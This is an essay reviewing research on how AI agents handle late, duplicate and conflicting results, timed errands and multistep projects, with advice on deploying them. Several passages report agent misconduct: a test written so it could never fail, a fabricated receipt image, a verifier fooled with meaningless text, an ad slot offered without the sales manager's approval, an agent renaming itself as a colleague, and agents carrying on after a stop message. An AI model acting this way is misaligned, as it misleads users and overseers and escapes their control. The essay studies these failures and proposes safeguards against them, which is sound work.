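Overall task success is a poor measure of how an agent handled one report, because the agent may respond correctly and fail on something else, or ignore the report and succeed by luck. The closest earlier benchmark, *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), has this problem. It has a manager agent direct subagents while files change between requests. The best of 12 models, Claude Fable 5, passed 192 of 258 requests, but only 44 requests came right after a change, and the scores don't separate missed changes from other mistakes.

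Zeng and colleagues instead wrote an *Event Response Contract* for each task. The agent never sees it. The contract sets out:

- what the agent has to change because of the new result
- what valid work it has to preserve
- what it must avoid, such as submitting something twice
- what it has to check again
- what must be true when the run ends

The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. The first four parts cover the process and the fifth covers the outcome. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, and the *Dynamic Replanning Score* gives process and outcome equal weight:

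score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

Here *P* is the average of the process parts that apply to the task, and *Q* is the outcome score.

In one task, the main agent coordinates a research proposal on image generation. Once there is a provisional version, a subagent reports that the proposal should also cover efficiency, including speed and peak memory use. GPT-5.6 Terra added these requirements (1 point) and kept the original goals (1 point), but didn't check the revised proposal (0 points). The contract prohibited nothing in this case, so P leaves out that part and equals (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The final proposal met every requirement, so Q = 1. The score is 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 83.3.

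A grader that looked only at the proposal would have given it full marks. The example also shows the controller's limits, since the maximum wait ran out and the report arrived before at least one of the others that should have come first.

Zeng and colleagues tested the scoring by running programs written to respond correctly to each event. These programs scored 96.4 to 98.8, so the contracts can be met. When three models continued without access to the new result, they scored 3.7 to 16.1. They earned some points because an agent that does nothing new can still preserve valid work.

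### Duplicates and failed subagents

Nine agents attempted every task three times. Their overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages for the eight situations differ much more:

| Situation | Example | What the agent should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate report | A message that some work is complete arrives a second time | Avoid repeating work | 8.6 |
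| Failed subagent | A delivery agent declines its part of an order | Reassign that part and keep the other routes | 12.2 |
| Partial result | Some columns arrive before the full merged table | Treat them as provisional | 21.3 |
| Late authoritative result | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary | Correct the record | 29.1 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | Weigh the evidence, whatever order it came in | 31.2 |
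| Stale report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new $42 agreement | Keep the new agreement | 40.2 |
| Wider scope | An audio file arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | Make it play across the slides | 57.5 |
| Delayed key result | A diagnosis is late and fewer subagents can run | Decide whether to wait or cancel | 60.7 |

The duplicate score is weak evidence that agents can't leave finished work alone. If the main agent ends the run before the duplicate result arrives, it scores zero, even though it may have done nothing wrong. An agent that received the duplicate and ignored it should usually earn some points for preserving its work, so an average of 8.6 suggests that many of the runs ended early. The published averages don't separate these runs from those with real mistakes.

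A low score for failed subagents is more worrying, because part of the job remains undone. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 35.8 for failed subagents, and no other agent scored above 16.8. Qwen3.7 Plus had the highest score for delayed key results, at 85.9, but scored only 6.9 for failed subagents, so an agent's overall score is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular kind of problem.

Zeng and colleagues also labelled the problems in a sample of 106 runs. The most common was unreliable checking. In one run, the agent wrote a test that would print "FAIL" without registering a failure, so the test could never fail. In another, the agent couldn't find a receipt it needed and generated an image of one with invented contents.

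### Is it better to wait for every result?

A cautious main agent could wait until all its subagents had finished and read their results together. Zeng and colleagues ran the same tasks this way, and every agent completed more of them. These are six of the nine:

| Agent | Response score | Tasks solved, results together | Tasks solved, results as they came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
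| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Average of all nine | 32.6 | 29.7% | 26.0% |

Several of these drops are small enough that they could be due to chance, but chance alone would rarely lower all nine scores. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens when results came one at a time, and Terra's main agent used twice as many.

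Part of the loss may come from agents that stop before all the results arrive, which they can't do in the same way when the results arrive together. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had half of the plans. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent, so those plans never arrived.

Other agents acted too soon. One task was to recover records from an encrypted database log. When the subagents' results came one at a time, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each opened the database before any subagent had reported, then filled in the records by guesswork and left one value at 100 instead of 150. Both decoded the log first when the results came together. The subagents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either case, so the difference was whether the main agent examined the log before acting. A few pairs of runs aren't enough to prove that the timing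 of the results caused this.

Handling reports well also doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish the job. Qwen3.7 Plus had a better response score than DeepSeek V4 Pro but solved only about half as many tasks.

To test whether agents forget to reconsider their plans, Zeng and colleagues told three agents to rebuild the whole remaining plan after every result, while keeping completed work. Response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The study doesn't report whether the agents obeyed, so the small gain could mean that they ignored the instruction or that their new plans were no better. The instruction also can't help an agent that ends the run before the result arrives.

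### When the job is mostly waiting

In some tasks, the agent has nothing useful to do until something happens. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 such tasks in ten imitation web apps. In one, the agent has to watch a jobs page, apply if a new role mentions Kubernetes (a software tool) in its requirements, and tell the user. The agents use an ordinary browser and don't get notifications as they do in Gaia2, so they have to notice changes on the page.

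In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report, and in 42 it also has to act, such as by opening each message to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the event it is waiting for never happens. The agent passes these only if it is still watching when time runs out, so an agent that falsely reports the event fails.

Maldaner and colleagues gave agents one of two tools. The first, *sleep*, pauses the agent for a time it chooses, after which it has to look at the page again. The second, *wait_for*, takes a description of the event. It compares the page's text with an earlier copy about once a second and asks the model about a change only when it finds a new one. These are the results for GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, with tasks lasting up to 10 or 40 minutes:

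| | 10 minutes, wait_for | 10 minutes, sleep | 40 minutes, wait_for | 40 minutes, sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

With *sleep*, agents tended to pause for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, before checking the page again. Over 40 minutes, these repeated checks made the typical task almost ten times as expensive.

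Some agents also ended the task before the event, which accounted for most of the 40-minute failures with *sleep*. In some of the shorter runs, GPT-5.4 reported that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user, as if the user had asked it to look once rather than keep watching.

The waiting tool wasn't better at everything. On the 10-minute tasks that required some action, GPT-5.4 solved 21 with *wait_for* and 25 with *sleep*. The difference could be luck, but *wait_for* reads only the open page, so it may miss a change that appears only inside a message or calendar entry. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen 3.5 9B solved about half the tasks with either tool.

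Speed matters less here than in Gaia2. Most awaited events leave a lasting trace, such as an email that stays in the inbox, so an agent that notices a minute late can still succeed. Gaia2's shoe buyer has only 27 seconds. GPT-5.4's median reaction times were all longer than that, although they include the time it took to act and fill in the form that ends the task.

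## Can the weaknesses be trained or engineered away?

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by changing the software around the model (the scaffold) and by training the model. The simplest software change is to let the agent make several tool calls at once, which can save time and tokens on Gaia2 but doesn't raise scores. Froger and colleagues' conclusion that the limits lie in the models rather than the scaffold is too strong, because they compared only two scaffolds and elsewhere call parallel work promising for scenarios that need several actions within seconds.

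They also recommend *adaptive compute*, which means the agent thinks briefly about routine steps and longer about hard ones. Two other research teams have built versions of this for games.

### A fast model and a slow one

Wen and colleagues tested agents in three games they call the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a partner who acts independently. The game advances each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game uses a default, such as keeping the snake going straight.

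Their system, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. The slow one, DeepSeek R1, plans several moves ahead. The fast one, DeepSeek V3, chooses each move. They share information in one direction:

1. The planner receives a snapshot of the game and starts reasoning. It may still be reasoning several moves later, when the snapshot is out of date.
2. Towards the end of each step, the fast model receives the current state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far, finished or not.
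3. The fast model picks a move before the step ends.

In one game of Snake, V3 on its own went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. R1 on its own identified the apple as a trap, but the snake had kept moving, so R1's reasoning was based on a position two steps old. AgileThinker used the planner's unfinished reasoning and went for a safer apple.

Scores run from 0 to 1. When Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker fell from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder and kept the time per step at 8,000 tokens, the fast model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

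The fast model needs enough time to use the plan. AgileThinker scored poorly with only 500 tokens per move. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, so anyone who adopts this design has to tune the allowance for each task.

AgileThinker also won on a real clock:

| System | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
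| Fast model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planner alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

But each step in that test lasted six minutes. DeepSeek's servers took about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the tightest setting, 4,000 tokens, would take about three minutes. At that speed, Gaia2's shoe buyer could generate about 570 tokens in its 27 seconds, close to the allowance that was too small for the fast model. A quicker server would help, but these results don't show that AgileThinker could buy the shoes in time.

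The design also needs access to the planner's reasoning as it is generated, and Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide that access. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, because the two models run at the same time and can generate more text per step than either would alone.

### Training with the clock running

AgileThinker's designers decide in advance how much time each model gets. Schneider and colleagues instead tried to teach a single model when to stop thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Frogger (a road-crossing game much like Freeway) and Snake. The model plays each starting position eight times, and training strengthens the choices it made in the better attempts. They made three changes to the usual method:

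- **The clock runs during training.** The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move.
- **News arrives in the middle of a thought.** Each new state of the game goes straight into the text the model is working from, so it can change its mind before it acts.
- **The game speeds up gradually.** Training begins with 1,600 tokens between updates and ends at the speed of the test.

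The gap between updates after *n* training steps is:

gap = 1,600 × r^⌊n/40⌋, where r = (final gap / 1,600)^(40/640)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so the gap changes once every 40 steps over 640 steps. For a final gap of 50 tokens, r is about 0.81, so the gap shrinks by about a fifth each time.

The second change removes a limit of Gaia2's scaffold, which shows an agent nothing new until it finishes its current thought. Models without this training often treated corrections that appeared mid-reasoning as unreliable. The training may also reduce this problem, but nobody has tested whether it does.

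Schneider and colleagues kept one version of each game out of training. In Frogger, the model had to cross the road and return to its starting square. In Snake, it had to eat five numbered items in order. These are the average rewards on the two unfamiliar versions, as a share of the maximum, over a range of speeds:

| Method | Did training include a clock? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | Yes | 83% |
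| Fixed limit on each thought | Yes | 61% |
| AgileThinker | No | 18% |
| Ordinary training | No | 18% |

The fixed-limit method cuts off the model's reasoning when time is up and forces a move, so the model always acts, but often badly. On the unfamiliar Frogger task at the highest speed, the model using this method won 24% of games and lost the rest through bad moves. The model with ordinary training lost every game because it was still reasoning when a car arrived. The model trained with all three changes won 69% of games, lost 19% by acting too late, and lost 12% through bad moves.

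AgileThinker's 18% is weak evidence of how well it works under the conditions it was designed for. Schneider and colleagues built it from their own small model, which had trained only on paused games, and allowed 50 to 400 tokens between updates, whereas Wen and colleagues never allowed fewer than 4,000. AgileThinker did hold up better than ordinary training as the games got faster, losing about half its reward on the unfamiliar tasks where ordinary training lost nearly all of it.

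The three changes didn't contribute equally. These are the rewards in Snake as Schneider and colleagues added them one at a time:

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | Unfamiliar task, 200 tokens | Unfamiliar task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 16% | 2% | 17% | 1% |
| Running clock | 56% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Plus news in mid-thought | 94% | 60% | 67% | 57% |
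| Plus gradual speed-up | 94% | 85% | 89% | 60% |

Most of the improvement comes from the running clock. At high speed, its benefit carried over to an unfamiliar task with a new set of rules in the same game. The gradual speed-up added 25 points on familiar tasks at the highest speed but only three on the unfamiliar one, and those three could be luck if each row of results comes from a single training run.

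### Agents that ask for new instructions

Nobody has yet published a test of either method on Gaia2. Other researchers have tried to raise Gaia2 scores directly. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* tried changing how a main agent works with its subagents. Usually the main agent gives a subagent a goal, some background, a set of tools and a limit on steps, and can't change any of them until the subagent finishes. In the paper's system, POrchestra, a subagent that runs into trouble can pause and report its progress, what it needs and the evidence. The main agent then changes the instructions, and the same subagent continues with its memory intact.

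In one Gaia2 scenario, the user wants a wine-bar visit added to the calendar and an email sent to Deniz. If Deniz confirms within three minutes, the agent should also book a cab and message a group. The main agent first assigns a subagent only the calendar entry and the email. When an email arrives from Nalani instead, the subagent stops and reports it. The main agent tells it to ignore the email if it's unrelated, watch for Deniz's reply, and book the cab and message the group if he confirms.

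The study ran POrchestra and a plain ReAct loop on 32 scenarios from each of four splits. The table gives the number solved:

| Model | System | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time | Total of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | ReAct | 16 | 27 | 9 | 8 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | POrchestra | 18 | 29 | 10 | 12 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ReAct | 12 | 24 | 12 | 9 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | POrchestra | 19 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 71 |
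| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 11 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | POrchestra | 14 | 25 | 14 | 8 | 61 |

The gains with the DeepSeek models are larger but harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash is the main agent in every POrchestra run, so the DeepSeek runs with POrchestra also use a second model. Only the first pair compares results with one model throughout, and its difference of nine scenarios out of 128 could be chance. On Time, the three models together solved 24 of 96 scenarios with ReAct and 29 with POrchestra, which doesn't clearly show that POrchestra helps with deadlines.

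Still, POrchestra did better than the five other multi-agent systems the study tested, all of which scored below the plain ReAct loop with Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed division of labour seems to work badly when the environment changes. AutoAgents, which fixes every agent's role at the start, solved none of the Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models.

The timing of the reports also matters. When the main agent instead stepped in every five, ten or 20 steps, more frequent checks helped on Adaptability but could lower the overall score by interrupting the subagent's work. This may be related to the earlier finding that telling agents to replan after every result barely helped.

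The study also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to be the main agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagents. The small model first learned to copy Gemini's decisions on 512 other Gaia2 scenarios. It then learned from subagents' requests that exposed a fault in an earlier instruction. For each of these requests, a copy of the model wrote a hint about what the main agent should have done, and training moved the main agent's decisions towards those it would have made after seeing the hint. The method also reinforced decisions from successful runs.

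| Main agent | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 31.3% | 65.6% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen, after copying Gemini | 45.3% | 75.0% | 34.4% | 20.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen, after both stages | 43.8% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 49.2% |
| None (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ReAct) | 37.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 44.5% |

Training produced a large improvement, from 29.7% to 49.2%, but much of it only made up for the harm done by the untrained main agent, which was worse than having no main agent. The trained version scored less than five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash working alone. The 49.2% may also be slightly too high, because the study compared several training settings on the same test scenarios, and its final settings were the ones that scored best.

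### Learning from past errands

Training a model takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders can't always do it with a commercial model. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and gave it written rules instead. After each errand, GPT-5-mini writes a rule based on what it did and whether it succeeded. One rule is to look up attendees' addresses in Contacts before emailing them. Before a new errand, another model picks the 20 most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

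The agent collected its lessons on eight of Gaia2's ten phones and took the test on the other two. Its score rose from 43.1% to 51.4% on Execution and from 53.6% to 60.7% on Search. The lessons mainly helped it do reliably what it could already do sometimes. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on Execution and 10.6 on Search, while the share it solved at least once rose less. Giving the agent the full records of earlier runs as examples didn't help.

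The test is small, with 48 Execution and 28 Search scenarios, and it leaves out Time and Adaptability. On tau2-bench, the average score rose by only about one point with lessons from that benchmark's own training tasks. In the telecoms tasks, where the agent has to guide a customer through steps on the customer's own device, the share solved in all three runs fell from 10% to zero. Allard and colleagues suggest that written rules work less well when success also depends on what another person does.

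Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Gaia2, using the verifier's pass or fail as the reward. This kind of training is unstable and can collapse if the settings are wrong, so their method trains eight copies in parallel and regularly tests each on a separate set of scenarios. If one of the two weakest copies is far behind, it is given the weights of a stronger copy, with some of the settings changed at random. If the gap is smaller, only its settings change.

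On the held-out phones, the eight copies did better on average than eight independent training runs with the same computing budget. Xu and colleagues show the Gaia2 result only as a curve and don't give scores for each split, so we can't tell whether the model got better at meeting deadlines or only at ordinary tasks.

The paper does give figures for AppWorld, its other benchmark of everyday apps, where the average rose from 77.0% to 84.7% on the normal test and from 56.8% to 63.2% on a harder one. But a developer would normally keep only the copy that did best in the trial tests. On the harder test, that copy scored 64.2% with the new method and 68.4% with independent training. The new method made poor runs much rarer, but it didn't always improve the best model.

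### Do the gains carry over?

The case for training with a running clock is strong within the games but much weaker for errands. Schneider and colleagues used one small model, and even their unfamiliar tasks had the same boards and moves as the training tasks. They point out that the gradual speed-up requires controlling how fast the world moves, which is possible only in a simulator. Researchers can control the clock on Gaia2's simulated phone, so they could try the method there.

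Phone errands also reward different habits than games do. In Frogger, standing still is often fatal, and a bad move loses only one game. On a phone, the right action is often to wait, and a message sent too early can't be taken back. A model that learned from games to act before it was sure might meet more deadlines but make more mistakes. The Time split on its normal clock would measure both effects, because a wrong action and a late one each fail the run.

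Training on Gaia2 means agents don't have to transfer skills from games to errands, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Allard and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reserved the same two phones for testing, so their agents couldn't have memorised the contents during training. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses different scenarios for training and testing but doesn't say whether the phones also differ, so its trained agent may already have worked with the same contacts and calendars.

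Separating training and evaluation tasks isn't always enough. In a set of puzzles that Xu and colleagues also used for training, 84.8% of the crossword clue-and-answer pairs in the evaluation sets appeared word for word in the training set, so they dropped the crosswords.

Testing on held-out phones also doesn't show whether the model has learned to exploit the verifier. An agent in training once learned to fool an early version of the verifier with meaningless text. Xu and colleagues grade the test with the same judge model that gave the rewards, so any trick that worked in training would also raise the test score. Their model could also learn the verifier's harmless quirks, such as its limit on extra messages, and score higher without improving in any way a user would notice. They don't report finding any such trick. Grading the final test with a different judge and having people check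 a sample of the passes would be an easy way to look for one.

Whether this spoils the benchmark depends on what it is used to measure. A company whose agents always use the same apps would want them to learn those apps, so a held-out phone is a fair test for that company. But the benchmark can't compare two models' general ability if only one has practised with Gaia2's 101 tools. Froger and colleagues expect trained systems to "eventually solve Gaia2". To show that such a system had improved at errands in general, its developers would have to test it on apps it had never used. Xu and colleagues trained models on both Gaia2 and AppWorld, which share many kinds of app, but they don't report training a model on one and testing it on the other.

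## What do the results mean for putting agents to work?

Anyone who wants to hand errands to an agent now needs to know how often existing models finish requests like theirs, and how much damage those models do when they fail.

### Everyday requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary use. The researchers started from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped similar requests, had a language model describe each group, and gave the descriptions to developers, who built 100 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a short request and a workspace of typically 188 files, including emails, calendars and receipts. Some files are out of date or contradict each other. The difficulty comes more from these messy records than from changes that happen while the agent works.

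The first version, from November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. A December revision covered 19 models in five scaffolds, with 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in both versions, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were about one percentage point behind.

An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, even though some requirements matter more than others. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files behind the decision. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required files. The user had asked for the files, so the omission matters, but 98% of the attempts would have satisfied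 someone who only needed the right restaurant.

*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that omissions like this accounted for 51% of failures in the November results. In 87% of those cases, the agent had already found the missing information. A user who reads the answer can often fix such a failure with one more question.

Safety failures are more serious. In the December results, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety requirement. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reported 15.7% for November. Among attempts that got all the work right, 11.2% still failed on safety. In a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment or a wrong amount.

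The 17.1% probably overstates how often agents do something dangerous. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed to make sure someone would collect a child from school, and an agent could fail that requirement by not mentioning the pickup. The language model that judged the attempts also seems too strict on safety. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 81 of its 84 safety passes but only 10 of its 17 safety failures.

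### Whole projects

Many jobs people would like to delegate consist of errands that depend on each other. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later stages use decisions, numbers and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal scaffold and 38.5% in a fuller one, but no combination of model and scaffold finished a whole project.

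The last result follows almost directly from the one before. If projects had only five subtasks and the agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each subtask, it would finish about 0.8% of projects (0.385⁵).

Chua made a more informative comparison by scoring some subtasks both inside complete projects and on their own, with identical criteria. Agents did substantially worse inside the projects, so an agent's record on isolated subtasks overstates how well it will do them within a longer project. Early mistakes probably spread to later stages, and the agent also has more to keep track of. In an earlier test with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that planning mistakes and forgotten constraints became the main failures as tasks got longer.

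Better memory alone may not be enough. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over software projects, working from a long history of requests, and delivered everything required in 5% of cases. When they were also given a correct list of the current requirements, they did so in only 8%.

Progress on long jobs can be fast, though. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test that the software company Replit uses to choose its models, in which agents build complete web products over many requests. Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds that fully worked rose from 3% to 53% on the public products, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Even so, the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the individual test plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely.

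For now, it makes sense to delegate a project one stage at a time and have a person check each stage's result before the next stage uses it.

### Does the agent succeed every time?

Koc and colleagues ran each task three times at each of three effort settings. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 43.9% of its attempts. If it had the same independent chance on every task, it would pass all three attempts 8.5% of the time (0.439³), or about 9% after allowing for the different success rates at the three effort settings. It actually passed all three 25.0% of the time.

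The difference arises because some tasks are much easier for the agent than others. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then:

pass@1 = average of p over all tasks

pass^3 = average of p³ over all tasks

The more an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks, the closer the two averages are. Qwen's failures do cluster, but they still depend a good deal on luck.

The table shows how three attempts turned out, in percent. The first row is a calculation for an agent with the same average as GPT-6 Astra but an equal chance of success on every task.

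| | Solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal 62.5% chance on every task | 24.4 | 70.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | 48.8 | 26.3 | 24.9 |
| Average of all agents on ShellBench | 26.5 | 33.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on CoworkerBench | 50.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 75% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and its accuracy on a single attempt was 62.5%. Rubio-Licht mistakenly describes the 75% as its accuracy in one test, which dropped to 49% when the test was repeated. Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge is also somewhat inconsistent, so the agents may be a little steadier than the table suggests.

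Failures cluster on certain tasks, which helps anyone who can choose what to delegate. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of its attempts overall, but it solved about half of the tasks every time. A company that found out which of its own tasks the agent completes reliably could delegate those and keep the rest.

A test of an agent would have to use the actual errands it will be given, because similar errands can turn out very differently. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that simulated household robots cooked hot dogs in every attempt, bacon in only 20% of attempts, and pizza in none. They installed a modem in all ten attempts but a scanner in only three of ten.

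Three successful trials are not enough to trust an agent with an errand. An agent that fails one time in five will succeed three times in a row about half the time. After ten trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 26%. After 30 such trials, the limit is about 10%. These limits hold only if the trials resemble later use, with the same tools, kinds of interruption and model version.

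Retrying helps only with tasks in the middle column of the table, and only if someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no harm. In CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others. In half of these tasks, the agent did something it was not supposed to do in at least one failed run.

### A few actions do the lasting damage

Barres and colleagues describe one such task, in which the agent manages the programme schedule at a television station and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell everyone affected, and get the sales manager's agreement before offering the advertiser another slot. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one of three runs, but offered the slot without approval in the other two. It later tried to take back one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it.

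*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent, in a simulated software company, that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have left both changes in place.

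Wang and colleagues then studied 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. Claude, an AI model, read each run and recorded where the error began and what might have caught it. The typical error began about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it.

A common safeguard is to save the agent's state at intervals and restore an earlier state when something fails. The annotator judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage, because the agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but an agent writes each request afresh, so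 the second may not match the first.

Three other safeguards would have covered more of the errors: an independent judge that looks at the evidence the agent ignored; a written contract, fixed before work begins, that sets out the goal and the permitted actions; and checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world again during the run. Nobody tried these safeguards on the 95 runs, so the findings show where they could help but not how well they work. Most of the runs involved answering research questions, where an agent has few chances to do lasting harm.

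CoworkerBench gives a reason to be careful with the independent judge. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them a list of what it had to do and avoid. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The models approved of the agent's work in all 30 readings of the two runs with the unapproved offer. An AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent about what the agent is allowed to do, so the reviewer needs the limits in writing.

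It is more dependable to let the agent read and draft freely but have it ask a person before it does anything that others will see or that it can't undo. In the Alex Turner run, the agent would have had to ask twice in 98 actions. The scaffold has to enforce this rule because a model can overlook an instruction to ask, just as some models acknowledged a stop message and carried on. Where the service allows it, a delay before sending or a free cancellation period gives similar protection.

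But confirmation takes time. In Gaia2's shoe errand, the agent has only 27 seconds to act after the shoes appear, and the user may not be looking at the phone. For errands like this, the user can approve the purchase in advance within limits, such as one pair in size 6 for less than $100. The scaffold should also have the agent check for new messages right before any action it can't undo. In the cab errand, a colleague's reply may arrive while the agent is still thinking about the order.

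### Choosing a model and its settings

When there was no urgent deadline, more thinking usually helped. On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, the best score at any setting, but Claude Fable 5.2 gained only three points. On Gaia2's timed errands, however, more thinking lowered GPT-5's score to zero. It is therefore sensible to start with high effort for work that can wait and low effort for urgent work, then test both settings on the servers and under the load that the agent will face.

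Higher effort is a weak safeguard against forbidden actions. In CoworkerBench, it cut them by only 10%, while it cut failures to do something required by 30%. An agent that thinks longer still needs limits on what it may send or promise.

The scaffold is worth testing too, because among the five highest-scoring models on ShellBench, changing the scaffold typically moved the score by about as much as changing the model. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that models often did better in their own developer's scaffold, but ShellBench's results only partly support this. All five OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one had its highest score in OpenAI's own Codex. Of the three Anthropic models, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 had its highest score in Claude Code.

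Prices vary far more than scores. The table combines ShellBench's results with its estimates of each attempt's cost at list prices. The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the pass rate.

| Model | Passed | Passed all three times | Failed a safety requirement | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
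| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 | $0.31 |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | 15.6% | $0.09 | $0.17 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% | $0.02 | $0.06 |

Qwen is the cheapest per success, but this measure treats a failure as if it cost nothing beyond the tokens. A fuller estimate is:

expected cost of an errand = cost per attempt + (1 − pass rate) × cost of a failure

On these figures, GPT-6.1 Sol is cheaper than Qwen if a failure costs the user more than about 68 cents, or two minutes' pay at $20 an hour. GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol only if a failure costs more than about $83, and the 1.1-point difference in their pass rates could be due to chance. But a user can't put the same price on every failure, because a missing file name wastes a few seconds while revealing a confidence may lose a customer. Harmful failures are therefore worth counting separately instead of averaging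 them with harmless ones.

### Do the scores predict performance in use?

The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Some features of the tests make them too pessimistic. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, and ShellBench's reviewers also considered difficulty when they chose tasks. An ordinary week of work includes many requests too easy for either benchmark.

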